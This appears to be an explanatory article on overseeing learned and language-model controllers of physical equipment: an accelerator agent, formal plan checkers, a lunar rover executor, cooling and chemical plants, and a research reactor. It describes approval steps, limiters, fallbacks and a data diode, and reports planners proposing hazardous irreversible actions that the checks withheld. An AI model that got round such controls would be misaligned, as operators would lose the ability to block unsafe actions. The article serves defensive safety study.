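The experiment ran on the real accelerator and produced plots for all the devices. The beam size showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists expected. The result is good evidence that the whole chain can work, from a typed sentence to moving magnets and a usable measurement.

The best-known figure is less well supported. Hellert and colleagues say the Assistant cut preparation time by "two orders of magnitude", a factor of about 100, from several hours to a few minutes. This is an estimate, because they did not time experts writing the same script. Going from five hours to three minutes is a factor of 100, but going from two hours to five minutes is a factor of only 24. It is also unclear whether the few minutes include the time the operator spends reading the code. The measurement still takes an hour, so even if preparation falls from five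 hours to three minutes, the whole job falls from six hours to a little over one.

Hellert and colleagues give no error rate for plans or scripts, and they don't report how often the planner chose the wrong channel, operators rejected or corrected its work, or the channel limits refused a command. One successful experiment can't supply these figures, but the stored records of everyday use could. A count of refused commands would be especially useful, because each refusal is a demand on the limiter and means that a bad command had already passed the human check.

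*Status of Osprey*, a May 2026 conference paper by Hellert, Martino and colleagues, reports deployments at seven US Department of Energy accelerator facilities and describes work at three of them, including the ALS. At Fermilab, near Chicago, Osprey compared old logbook entries with live readings and found that a past explanation of a fault no longer matched the machine, which Fermilab's experts confirmed. Osprey needed only read access for this comparison.

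At LCLS, an X-ray laser in California, Osprey set up an optimisation program that "substantially improved" the intensity of the laser's pulses during live operation, though the paper gives no figure. Such an optimiser picks each new setting after seeing the effect of the last. A reviewer can therefore approve in advance which settings it may change and how far, but not the exact sequence, much as the rover's drivers approve a zone and leave the track to AutoNav.

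### Replacing the planner

By the time of the status paper, Osprey's developers had replaced the planner that produced the hysteresis plan with a general-purpose coding agent, currently Claude Code, which JPL's engineers also used for the rover's routes. Hellert and colleagues argue that a small facility team cannot keep up with commercial agents that change every few weeks. They recommend that the team maintain the operator interface, the approvals, the channel limits and the connections to the machine, and treat the agent as a replaceable part.

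This follows the same logic as Simplex. Hellert and colleagues claim that no single misconfiguration can give the agent "unmediated access to the machine". That may well be true, but the claim is narrower than it sounds, because the channel limits and the container would still mediate access if human approval were switched off and nobody was reading the scripts.

The change also affects what operators see. The old planner had to produce a complete list of steps with declared inputs and outputs before any tool ran. In the status paper, the operator inspects a "proposed action", which could be a single command or a long script. Hellert's safety paper from the same conference still lists approval of plans, code and individual commands, so a facility can presumably ask for all three. It would have to make sure the coding agent writes a full plan first and then follows it.

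## Robot planners whose plans are checked by formal rules

Osprey checks only the form of a plan, because it has no description of what each step does to the accelerator. Some robot researchers give the checking program such a description, so it can work out the state of the equipment after every step and reject a well-formed plan that would lead to a forbidden state. This kind of check needs only a list of facts that are either true or false, not a physics simulation like the one JPL used for the rover's routes.

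### Changing a fuse

Suppose a robot has to replace a fuse behind the cover of a control panel. At the start, the power is on and the cover is closed. At the end, the new fuse should be in place, the cover closed and the power back on. An engineer has described five actions.

| Action | Must be true before | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | Power is on | Power is off |
| Open cover | Cover is closed | Cover is open |
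| Replace fuse | Cover is open | New fuse is in place |
| Close cover | Cover is open | Cover is closed |
| Switch on | Power is off | Power is on |

The engineer adds one rule for the whole job: the cover must never be open while the power is on.

The first plan is to switch off the power, open the cover, replace the fuse, close the cover and switch the power back on. For each action in turn, the checker confirms that the precondition holds and then updates its list of facts. The checker accepts the plan because the cover is never open while the power is on and the final facts match the goal.

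The second plan has the same actions but opens the cover before switching off the power. Every precondition still holds and the plan reaches the same goal, but the checker rejects it and can report the exact reason: after step 1, the cover is open and the power is on.

The checker tests the rule after every step, but it tests an action's preconditions only when that action begins. Making "power is off" a precondition for opening the cover would stop the second plan, but not a third one in which the robot switches the power back on before closing the cover.

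A rule written in temporal logic can also sound right and still allow a bad plan. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that temporal logic formulas combine true-or-false statements with operators such as "next" and "until", and that each formula separates the wanted sequences from the unwanted ones. "The cover stays closed until the power is off" sounds like the fuse rule, but it allows the third plan because the rule no longer applies once the power has been off, and the robot switches it back on later. "Never cover open and power on" rejects both bad plans. Rule writers can catch such mistakes by testing their rules on plans that ought to fail.

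*Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) checks plans against rules about the order of tasks in a factory. It turns the formula for each rule into an automaton, a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another, with some states marked as violations. A language model drafts the task plan from the product requirements, and software compiles that plan into an automaton as well. A plan is unsafe if it can reach a violation state.

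### After a rejection

The checker in *SafeInferCom* (2026) classifies plans as unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. The middle category is needed because a plan can be safe without achieving its goal, such as one that switches off the power to replace a fuse but stops there. In the paper's standard tests, "unsafe" mostly means that an action's precondition did not hold, which could be as harmless as a robot trying to put down a cup it isn't holding. A low rate of "unsafe" plans on such a test is therefore weak evidence about the risk of injury.

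A planner can use the reason for a rejection to correct its plan. *SAGE* (2026), a planner for household tasks, tracks only five kinds of fact, such as what the robot has found and what it is holding. Its checker returns a named type of error, for example that the robot tried to pick up an object before finding it, so the planner can repair that part of the plan instead of starting again. Repeated checking takes computing time. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes attempts to train a neural network to imitate the formal checker. This is faster, but the assurance then depends on the network's training data, which defeats much of the purpose of a formal check.

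A planner with a limited number of repair attempts may also use them all without producing a plan that passes, and then the robot does nothing. For the fuse job, that would be tolerable if a technician were standing by and the work could wait, but much less so if the plant needed the panel back in service within minutes.

### Acting without knowing all the facts

The fuse checker started with the information that the power was on and the cover was closed. *SafeInferCom* also assumes that the robot can observe everything and that every action works. A repair robot at a remote site cannot rely on either assumption, so no checker can verify the whole plan in advance.

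Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, designed an executor for this situation and tested it in simulation. Their main example is set at an uncrewed outpost near the Moon's south pole, where a power unit's breaker has tripped. The rover resets it, and it trips again within seconds because a module inside the unit has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but it is also broken. The only good modules are in a neighbouring unit that is switched on, and pulling one out permanently damages its connector. The flight rules require approval from Earth before the rover does this. Getting approval takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon.

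Planning researchers already had two rules for acting on uncertain facts. The strict rule, from a program called K-replanner, requires the robot to verify all of an action's preconditions before taking it. The permissive rule, from FF-Replan, allows any action unless the robot knows that a precondition is false. Huang and colleagues use the permissive rule for reversible actions and the strict rule for irreversible ones. A rover that looks for a spare on the wrong shelf loses some time, but if it wrongly removes a module, it leaves a damaged connector that it cannot repair.

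They call an action irreversible if the robot cannot get back to the earlier state using its own reversible actions. The label depends on the robot, since a human crew could replace the connector. Only two actions in their outpost are irreversible: removing a module from a unit that is switched on, and handing over cargo at its destination, where it locks into place.

### How the executor releases an action

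The executor, called Thoth, marks every fact as true, false or undecided. It starts from a small set of trusted facts, such as surveyed locations, and after that only measurements can change the marks. The planner receives the inventory as a set of guesses, but Thoth never adds these to its list of facts. It also never adds any statement the language model generates, including that the job is finished.

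After each action, Thoth uses its sensors to check whether the intended effect occurred. The result can be true, false or undecided. If the shelf is out of the camera's view, for example, there is no evidence either way, so the fact becomes undecided, even if Thoth had marked it as true before.

The language model chooses the overall strategy, the order of exploration and the route to each viewpoint. It can also diagnose faults that nobody described to Thoth. Each time the model proposes an action, Thoth reads the equipment's telemetry and then applies the rule for that class of action.

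A reversible action goes ahead unless one of its preconditions is known to be false. If the action relies on a guess and fails, Thoth records the guess and requires a measurement before any action can rely on it again. This stops the planner from, for example, repeatedly trying the same empty shelf.

An irreversible action goes ahead only if every precondition is known to be true. If some are undecided, Thoth finds the quickest set of measurements that would settle all of them before their deadlines. Reading an item's serial plate takes 5.7 seconds. Identifying an item already in the gripper takes 153.6 seconds, because the rover has to put it down, read the plate and pick it up again. If the rover has to be somewhere else to take a measurement, the planner plans the move.

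Approval from Earth is simply another precondition, one that only a reply from Earth can settle. A planner that wrongly "remembers" an approval gains nothing by it, which is the protection that Du and colleagues wanted for accelerator agents. A request takes 4.27 seconds in each direction plus 300 seconds for a flight controller's review, 308.5 seconds altogether. If Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, the rover must send it no later than

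925 − 308.5 = 616.5 seconds.

In one simulated run, the language model first proposed the request at 723.5 seconds, and Thoth stopped the mission a tenth of a second later in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold. A certified hold identifies the blocked action and includes a proof that no policy relying on verified knowledge could carry it out during the rest of the mission. An ordinary halt means only that a procedure had no further instructions.

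The main safety proof is that Thoth's list starts out correct and only correct measurements change it, so any precondition marked as true is true. As in Simplex, the proof doesn't depend on the quality of the planner. But in Simplex the fallback can always recover, whereas nothing can undo an irreversible action, so here the evidence has to come before the action. The proof assumes that conclusive measurements are correct, that actions change only the facts listed for them, and that nothing changes between the last telemetry reading and the action.

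### The lunar tests

Huang and colleagues ran 165 missions in a physics simulation of a rover, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the language model. They also ran 254,000 much simpler trials in which a conventional search program replaced the language model and random draws replaced the physics.

In 21,000 of the simpler trials, all with correct measurements, Thoth's split rule never released an irreversible action on a false precondition. This held even in trials where every plan containing an irreversible action was deliberately spoiled, and in others where every inventory entry was false. The permissive rule released such an action in 7.4 to 8.3 per cent of trials across the range of planner fault rates. It did so because its ordinary plans rarely included a measurement before the irreversible step, not because of the deliberate faults.

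The clean result in those trials mainly confirms that the program implements the proof. The physics simulation is more informative because a real language model did the planning. In 58 runs with the split rule, Thoth received 23 proposals for irreversible actions with an undecided precondition and withheld them all. The experimenters had inserted four of these proposals, and the model produced the other 19. In 36 runs with the permissive rule, the executor carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. Six were deliveries onto an occupied stand, and two were removals from a unit that was switched on.

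Fifty-eight runs without a hazardous action would be weak evidence of safety by themselves, because a true hazard rate of 5 per cent would still produce that result about one time in twenty if the runs were independent. The proof makes a much lower rate believable, but it depends on accurate measurements. In the physics simulation, 40 of 5,537 sensed values (0.72 per cent) were wrong. The simpler trials produced no hazardous action until the sensing error rate reached 5 per cent, when two trials in 1,000 contained one.

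That apparently comfortable margin comes from a simulated camera and from errors that Huang and colleagues drew independently. They leave shadows and correlated visual obstructions to later work. They also used generous lighting, with the Sun fixed 12 degrees above the horizon. The Moon's axis tilts only about 1.5 degrees, so at this site, half a degree from the pole, the real Sun never climbs much above 2 degrees. A long shadow that spoils one plate reading could easily spoil the next.

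### What refusals cost

Huang and colleagues compared the three rules on nine missions that involved a fault, an obstacle or a wrong record. They ran each mission three times.

| | Split rule | Strict rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, out of 27 runs | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median mission time | 991 s | 1,098 s | 801 s |
| Median number of physical actions | 24 | 32 | 21 |

The permissive rule completes almost as many missions as the others and is faster, so a buyer who saw only those figures might choose it.

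The delay caused by a single refusal varied widely. In 17 of 19 cases, the measurement before an irreversible action was one plate reading, which took 5.7 seconds. However, the rover can read a plate only with an empty gripper. In one delivery it had already picked up the cargo, so it had to put the cargo back, read the plate and pick the cargo up again, which took about eight minutes. The median time for that delivery was 1,177 seconds, against 412 under the permissive rule. A planner that read the plate before picking anything up would have avoided most of the delay, so better planning still saves time even when safety doesn't depend on it.

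Refusing an action can also save a mission. When the rover released cargo onto the occupied stand, the cargo ended up on the ground, where the robot could not pick it up. Counting the runs with inserted proposals, five of seven runs of that delivery were completed under the split rule and two of nine under the permissive rule.

A rule can also be too strict. In 319 of the simpler trials, the strict rule left the rover stuck, unable to determine whether its gripper held anything or what it held. The rover could read a plate only with an empty gripper and could put an object down only on a shelf known to be free, but it had to read a plate to find out which shelves were free. Nothing dangerous happened in these trials. The split rule let the rover try a shelf that was not known to be free, and none of its trials with correct measurements got stuck in this way.

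Of the 58 runs under the split rule in the physics simulation, 48 succeeded and four ended in a certified hold, three of them because Earth had denied the rover's request. So refusals ended few missions that could properly have continued. The mission clock stopped during every call to the language model, so the mission times exclude those calls. The calls took a median total of 744 seconds per run, not far below the mission time. With the clock running, the rover would probably have more often missed the deadline for asking Earth and gone into a hold.

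The split rule completed 20 of 21 runs on seven missions with faults or obstacles that the standard procedures in conventional space software had not anticipated. Those procedures completed none, but engineers needed only modest work to revise them for six of the missions. One conventional system completed four of the six after 39 minutes of engineering, and the other completed all six after just under four hours. The language model's advantage is that it can handle such problems while Earth is out of reach, a period that lasts 13.4 days at this site. On routine deliveries the standard procedures were faster, with a median of under eight minutes against twenty.

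### Gaps in the rules

The accepted fuse plan has a flaw that the checker could not find. Many electrical cabinets contain capacitors, which can hold a dangerous charge for minutes after someone switches the power off. The engineer's list of facts doesn't include stored charge, so a robot can open the cover immediately without breaking a rule. A waiting step is easy to add, but someone has to recognize the hazard first.

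Thoth's list had gaps too. It didn't link a closed radiator shutter to an overheating breaker, but the language model inferred the link and opened the shutter. The worst this gap could have caused was a failed mission, because every action involved was on the reversible list. Missing facts are much more dangerous when they concern the preconditions of an irreversible action, because nothing would prompt Thoth to measure them.

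People wrote the rule that divides actions into reversible and irreversible, and it classifies actions by what they do when they go as intended. Putting an item on a shelf counts as reversible, but the rover dropped items 10 times in 196 attempts at picking or placing, about 5 per cent, and it couldn't pick anything up from the ground. Drops ended five runs under the split rule. None of these counts as a hazardous action under Huang and colleagues' definition, although the robot could not undo a drop any more than it could undo damage to a connector.

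Anyone using the label in a plant would need to reconsider it first. The lunar rover loses only seconds by resetting a tripped breaker, but on an industrial panel, closing a breaker onto a live fault can damage equipment, so it would belong on the irreversible list.

### When the list of facts is wrong

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* warns that a plan can pass formal verification even if it relies on outdated perception or on movements the robot cannot physically make. In the fuse job, the power switch might read "off" even though a contact inside has welded shut. The checker would accept the plan, and the robot would open a live panel.

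*SLoSa* (2026) shows how much can depend on perception even in a simple task. It tested language-model planners on a real desktop robot arm that stacked blocks, with 30 planning trials for each planner, and the arm ran only plans that the checker had accepted. But a vision-language model, which interprets pictures as well as text, had prepared the problem for the checker by identifying the blocks and their positions and extracting the goal and safety constraints. If it mistook one block for another, both the planner and the checker would work from the same mistake. The paper also states that its household examples, such as putting a laptop on a table before a clock, test symbolic rules and not whether the robot will hit something.

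Investigators can trace such a mistake only if the system recorded where each fact came from. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) proposes a format for these records but reports no experiments. In its example of a robot that fastens screws, the system records each fact with its source and a level of confidence. A vision model supplies the screw's thread size, M3, with confidence 0.70, and the design file supplies the same size for the hole with confidence 1.00. The torque limit of 0.6 newton-metres comes from a table indexed by thread size and material. The system stores the plan with the queries and limits that justified it.

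If a screw later jams, an investigator could see that the check "compatible" returned yes even though it rested partly on a reading with confidence 0.70. The planner is supposed to hold back facts with low confidence, and the investigator could check the record to see whether it did. The 1.00 is also open to doubt, because it comes from a design file and the drilled hole may differ from the design. The rules also change. In the same example, the system lowers the torque limit to 0.55 after repeated jams, once a human expert has reviewed the change. An audit therefore needs the version of the table that was in force when the robot turned the screw.

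## Cooling plants and a chemical plant run by learned controllers

Replacing a fuse takes five steps, so a checker can examine the whole job before the robot starts. The controller of a cooling plant or a distillation column instead reads the sensors, changes a few settings, waits a few minutes and repeats the cycle for months. A learned controller in such a plant usually has no plan to show beyond its next adjustment, so its operators depend mostly on limits on what it can change. Google has used a learned controller to cool data centres, and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has used one to run part of a chemical plant.

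### From advice to direct control

Google's first version only made recommendations. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks trained on sensor records to predict a site's energy efficiency. Other networks forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could check each recommendation against the operating limits before staff decided whether to follow it.

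The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helped build in response. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sends the best permitted combination to the data centre. The software was already managing cooling at several sites by 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

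A five-minute cycle means 288 decisions a day. An operator who spent 30 seconds approving each one would need almost two and a half hours a day.

### How the software picks a setting

Gamble and Gao give few technical details, but a later experiment fills in many of them. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested an algorithm that they call similar to the one in Google's data centres. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that earn a high reward over time, and here the program earned more reward for using less energy. It controlled two plants that chill water for air conditioning, one on a university campus and one in a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. They worked with Trane, which supplies building control systems.

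The program chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Many are *setpoints*, target values for conventional controllers. In each cycle the program generates up to 100,000 combinations, all within 59 limits on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then forecast each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value of 24 sensor readings that should also stay within limits.

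The ten networks have the same design but start from different random values, so they disagree most about situations that the training data covered poorly. The program treats their disagreement as uncertainty. For a reading with an upper limit, it keeps a combination only if

average forecast + standard deviation ≤ limit.

If the limit is 45 °F (about 7 °C), a combination with an average forecast of 44.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4 passes, because the sum is 44.8. A combination with a cooler forecast of 44.1 but a standard deviation of 1.2 fails, because the sum is 45.3. The program then usually picks the passing combination with the lowest energy forecast, again adding a penalty for uncertainty.

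About one cycle in twenty, or about 14 a day, is an experiment. The program stays within the limits but favours promising combinations whose energy use is uncertain, because trying them produces useful data. An operator who sees an odd setting can't tell whether it is an experiment or a mistake unless the screen labels it.

### Two checks and a way back

Google's operators wrote a list of safety constraints that the cloud software must respect. The data centre's control system then checks every instruction again, against its own list of constraints. This second check would catch a fault in the cloud software or a garbled message, but not a wrong temperature limit that appeared in both lists.

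Operators can end AI control at any time, and the system ends it automatically if the AI violates a safety constraint. The site's conventional rules then take over, and Google's engineers designed the transfer to avoid sudden changes. Luo and colleagues' program also gave up control when it could find no permitted combination. If Google or Trane switched it off by hand, it could not resume until Trane flipped a switch.

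This resembles the Simplex architecture, with the conventional rules as the fallback, but Simplex switches to the fallback while it can still keep the system safe. A limiter that waits for a violation is good enough only if there is plenty of room between the limit and harm. Luo and colleagues could guarantee the 59 limits on settings, but they accepted small violations of the 24 limits on readings, which also depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building. That seems reasonable for air conditioning, where a slightly warm pipe is harmless, but it would be a poor rule for a vessel that can burst.

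### The savings, and what has happened since

Evans and Gao reported that the advisory system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. For direct control, Gamble and Gao reported an improvement of 12 per cent at launch, rising to about 30 per cent after nine months. All of these figures are Google's own. The 12 and 30 per cent figures compare energy used per unit of cooling with the sites' past performance, so they don't separate the controller's effect from that of other changes. Gamble and Gao also write that they deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings as a result.

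Luo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by alternating daily between the learned controller and Trane's conventional one for three months at each site. They compared only hours with similar weather and demand, and discarded data from the two hours after every changeover. The savings were about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other. The researchers worked for the companies supplying the technology, but they explained how they got these figures.

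It is unclear whether Google still runs its data centres this way. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives the company's average power usage effectiveness for 2025 as 1.09, meaning cooling and other overheads took 9 watts for every 100 used for computing. It doesn't mention AI control of cooling. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the system in the present tense but repeats the savings figures from 2016.

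Outsiders also disagree about whether to call Google's system reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues describe the two algorithms as similar, which is some evidence that it was. The label hardly matters for safety, because in either case a learned forecast determines which settings look acceptable.

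### The distillation column

Yokogawa's learned controller sets the chemical plant's valves itself, whereas conventional controllers in the chiller plants still work out how to reach a chosen temperature.

The valves belong to a distillation column that separates two substances with similar boiling points. They have to be set so that the liquid in the column stays at the right level, the product meets its specification, and the column uses as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow can quickly upset this balance. Conventional automatic control couldn't maintain it, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand.

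Yokogawa (2022) reported that its software had controlled the column for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and that the products were fit for sale. The plant then belonged to JSR, whose synthetic-rubber business became ENEOS Materials that April. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the controller after almost a year of operation. The same model kept working although the plant was modified during the shutdown.

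The existing control system continued to manage the rest of the process. The plant also kept its interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, and its emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment. Yokogawa's announcements don't specify how many valves the software could move, or how far and how often it could move them. They also don't report how many times the interlocks or the shutdown equipment were needed.

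The only evidence for the reported benefits comes from the companies themselves. The 40 per cent cut in steam and carbon dioxide is relative to the steam that operators previously needed to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant's use. Yokogawa also reports that "no problems were observed", without defining a problem, and one trouble-free year is weak evidence about rare failures.

Little has been published since. PTQ's trade newspaper *Refining India 2025* (2025) still uses the 35-day trial to illustrate the method, and ENEOS Materials doesn't seem to have published a later operating record for the column.

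### Approving a controller in advance

JSR and Yokogawa's checks took place before the controller took over and did not cover each adjustment it made afterwards. The software learned on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design information. They then checked its behaviour against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. Veteran operators judged whether its instructions were satisfactory.

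Asking the veteran operators was a good idea, because they knew the column better than any written rule could describe it. But the order of the steps suggests that they were still operating the valves at that stage. If so, they were judging each instruction from a state that their own adjustments had produced. A controller that always opens a valve slightly too far could look fine in such a test, because the operators would keep correcting the column. The error would build up only once the controller operated the valves itself. A simulator can reveal the error earlier if it matches the real column closely enough.

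If the controller fails, Google's system falls back on a set of rules. At the column, conventional control had already proved inadequate, so the fallback was presumably a person, who could get out of practice. Yokogawa lists as a benefit that experienced operators no longer need to control the column around the clock, and ENEOS Materials mentions that such people are retiring. The companies prepared responses to a malfunction of the AI but haven't published them. An operator who suddenly had to take over the valves would need to know what the controller had been doing and what it predicted would happen next. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the software's advantages but doesn't describe what an operator sees.

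### One setting on three displays

An example from Luo and colleagues shows what an operator could learn from different displays. A sensor in the main supply pipe had to read no more than 45 °F. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe. The controller had learned this difference from the data, so it could set the chiller to 47 °F, with a predicted reading of 45 °F in the pipe.

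On a screen that shows each action, "chiller: 47 °F" looks like a mistake, and a conscientious operator might well veto it. An operator who sees only the permitted range, which was 40 to 52 °F at one of the sites, has no reason to object but learns nothing about the action. A forecast that the pipe sensor will read 45 °F explains the setting, but the sensor's reading may differ from the water's true temperature. If the pipe sensor is faulty and the water is actually at 47 °F, the forecast hides the violation. Showing the setting next to the forecast at least reveals the two-degree gap, so someone can check the water with a thermometer.

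Forecasts show facility managers where the plant is heading, so they may also help managers recognise a problem that nobody wrote down as a constraint. Luo and colleagues found that managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a constraint, but had great difficulty listing all the constraints beforehand.

A forecast can also be accurate but little help in choosing settings. The conventional controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks trained on its records often learned to predict from the weather and the demand and to ignore the settings. Their forecasts scored well but were useless for deciding whether to run one chiller or two. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. Operators who only compared the forecasts with what happened would probably have missed it.

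Permitted ranges require the least attention, and people can approve them in advance, but they aren't always simple. One temperature limit depended on six other values, some of which could change over time. Other limits conflicted, so at times no combination was allowed. The team found some needlessly strict limits by regularly comparing the learned controller's choices with the conventional one's. This is much like asking "why this action and not that one?", and it seems more useful than a bare list of settings because it draws attention to where the two differ.

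For adjustments every few minutes, it probably makes sense to approve the ranges beforehand, display the forecast with the current settings, and raise an alarm when the forecast turns out wrong. For later investigation, a log should record both what the AI requested and what the equipment received for every action, because in Luo and colleagues' plants the building's own control system could alter a command before passing it on. This is a judgement based on how the systems work, as nobody compared these displays in tests with operators.

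Faster controllers give operators even less time to read each command before it takes effect. Phaidra (2026), which sells learned control for data centres, claims that its software for adjusting the liquid cooling of AI servers responds in under ten seconds. No operator could usefully approve those commands one by one.

### Decisions that last two hours

Some decisions in the same plant are slow enough to allow a plan that people can read. To avoid wear, Luo and colleagues' chillers could switch on and off at most once every two hours. After turning one off, the plant had to run without it for that long, far beyond the networks' 15-minute forecast. The team used rules based on engineers' knowledge and past data, instead of the networks, to make this decision.

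A plan for a chiller could be to turn it off at two o'clock, because the other chillers are expected to meet demand until four, and to turn it back on immediately if the supply water gets too warm. Turning it back on before four would require an exception to the two-hour rule, and an operator reading the plan could notice this before two o'clock. With one such decision every two hours, there would be at most 12 plans a day to read for each chiller, instead of 288 sets of settings.

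## A research reactor adjusted by a learned controller

A learned controller that cools a building can correct a poor setting five minutes later. Power in a nuclear reactor can change within seconds, so a controller there needs tighter limits. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026), software in Idaho automatically adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor roughly 2,000 kilometres away at Purdue University in Indiana. The software moved one auxiliary rod, while the reactor's protection system stayed in force.

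### What the July demonstration showed

PUR-1 produces at most 12 kilowatts of heat, about as much as a dozen hair dryers, according to Business Insider's *A nuclear reactor in Indiana has gone all-digital*. In 2019 it became the first American reactor licensed with fully digital controls, which make it much easier to send live readings to other computers.

Nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand during the demonstration, which linked high-performance computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. Researchers from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois began with a conventional control loop, which compares the measured power with a target and corrects the difference. They then added a reinforcement-learning model to make the loop more autonomous and smooth out small fluctuations in power.

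The laboratory did not state the reactor's power, how long the run lasted, how far the rod moved, or how large the fluctuations were before and after. It also did not say how the team trained the model, whether the model outperformed the conventional loop, or whether the protection system ever had to act.

Even the learned model's role is a little unclear. Idaho National Laboratory says the model ran in software that simulates the physical forces inside the reactor. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the model itself as the simulator. The laboratory's version makes more sense, because a simulator predicts the effects of the actions that a reinforcement-learning model chooses. But the laboratory doesn't specify which live rod movements came from the learned model and which came from the conventional loop.

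The laboratory calls the demonstration a first, without limiting the claim to one country. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, calls it a first for the United States, which is the safer claim.

A comparison with the conventional control loop would be the most useful missing result, because simple controllers already hold a reactor steady well. Tunkle (2025) compares reinforcement learning with a standard controller for microreactors, and adds noise to the signals. The comparison would also need more than one good run. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) criticises the usual practice of judging reactor controllers by how closely they follow a single trajectory, and evaluates its own controller across thousands of simulated runs.

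### Readings go out, but commands cannot come back

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, August 2026) describes the equipment at Purdue. The auxiliary rod holds neutron-absorbing indium foils in a sealed plastic container, and a motor moves the rod through the reactor pool. The rod is part of a test rig called CERVEROS, which has its own controller and sensors. The auxiliary rod in the July announcement is unnamed, but it is almost certainly this one, since both accounts involve PUR-1's digital twin and the DeepLynx data platform.

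Readings leave the reactor's control system through a data diode, a link whose hardware carries information in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at the sending end, a detector at the receiving end and no path back. The digital twin uses the readings to estimate the reactor's state and work out what the rod should do, but it can send commands only to the test rig. A faulty or hijacked twin therefore has no way to move the reactor's three control rods or switch off its protection system. This barrier is stronger than Osprey's permissions at the particle accelerator because nobody can remove it by changing a setting.

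However, a diode blocks only messages. The auxiliary rod sits in the same pool as the core, so a bad command to the test rig still changes the reactor's power. How much harm the command can do depends on how strongly the rod affects the core.

If the power goes too high, the protection system can insert the reactor's own control rods. *Designing a Digital Control System for Purdue University* (Ray, 2016) lists the requirement that these rods go from fully withdrawn to fully inserted in less than one second after a shutdown signal.

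### Reactivity and delayed neutrons

Each fission in the core releases neutrons, and some of these cause further fissions. If every generation of neutrons is as large as the last, the power stays constant. *Reactivity*, written ρ, measures how far the reactor is from this balance. If each generation is k times as large as the one before,

ρ = (k − 1)/k.

A reactivity of 0.0001 means that each generation of neutrons is about 0.01 per cent larger than the last. Most neutrons appear at the instant of fission and last for a ten-thousandth of a second at most. If all neutrons behaved this way, thousands of generations would pass every second. With a neutron lifetime of 0.0001 seconds, this reactivity would multiply the power by about 2.7 every second.

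Reactors are controllable because a small fraction of neutrons, β, arrives late. Some fission products release a neutron only when they decay, seconds or minutes after the fission. As long as ρ is well below β, the chain reaction can grow only as fast as these *delayed neutrons* arrive. If ρ reaches β, the reaction no longer depends on them, and power can rise too quickly for any operator to respond.

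The *period* is the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7. Treating all the delayed neutrons as one group that appears at an average rate λ gives a simple approximation:

period ≈ (β − ρ)/(λρ).

Typical values for uranium fuel are β = 0.0065 and λ = 0.08 per second. For a reactivity of 0.0001,

(0.0065 − 0.0001)/(0.08 × 0.0001) = 800 seconds,

or more than 13 minutes. For a reactivity of 0.003, the same formula gives about 15 seconds. Thirty times the reactivity shortens the period by a factor of 55, because the formula's numerator shrinks while its denominator grows.

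The second figure overstates the period. Theos and colleagues divide PUR-1's delayed neutrons into six groups with different decay rates and give a total β of 0.0075. Solving the full equation with their values gives a period of about 790 seconds for the small reactivity, almost the same as before, but only about 8 seconds for the large one. The average λ mostly reflects the slowest groups, whereas the faster groups matter more when power rises quickly. When the reactivity changes, power also jumps almost immediately, then settles into steady growth.

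| With PUR-1's six groups | Reactivity 0.0001 | Reactivity 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate jump in power | 1.3% | 66% |
| Period after that | about 790 s | about 8 s |
| Growth per second at that period | 0.13% | 13% |

These figures ignore the effect of temperature, which normally slows the rise.

### A weak rod is also a limit

A protection system might shut the reactor down when power is 20 per cent above its target. If the learned controller suddenly adds a reactivity of 0.0001 and leaves it there, power takes about two minutes to reach that limit. Power then rises by at most another 0.13 per cent during the second the control rods take to go in. If the controller could add 0.003, the first jump alone would take power far past the limit before the protection system responded.

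A rod that can add only 0.0001 in reactivity therefore keeps almost every possible command inside the safe envelope. A bug, an intruder or a badly trained model can withdraw the whole rod at the worst moment, but cannot make it add more than that amount.

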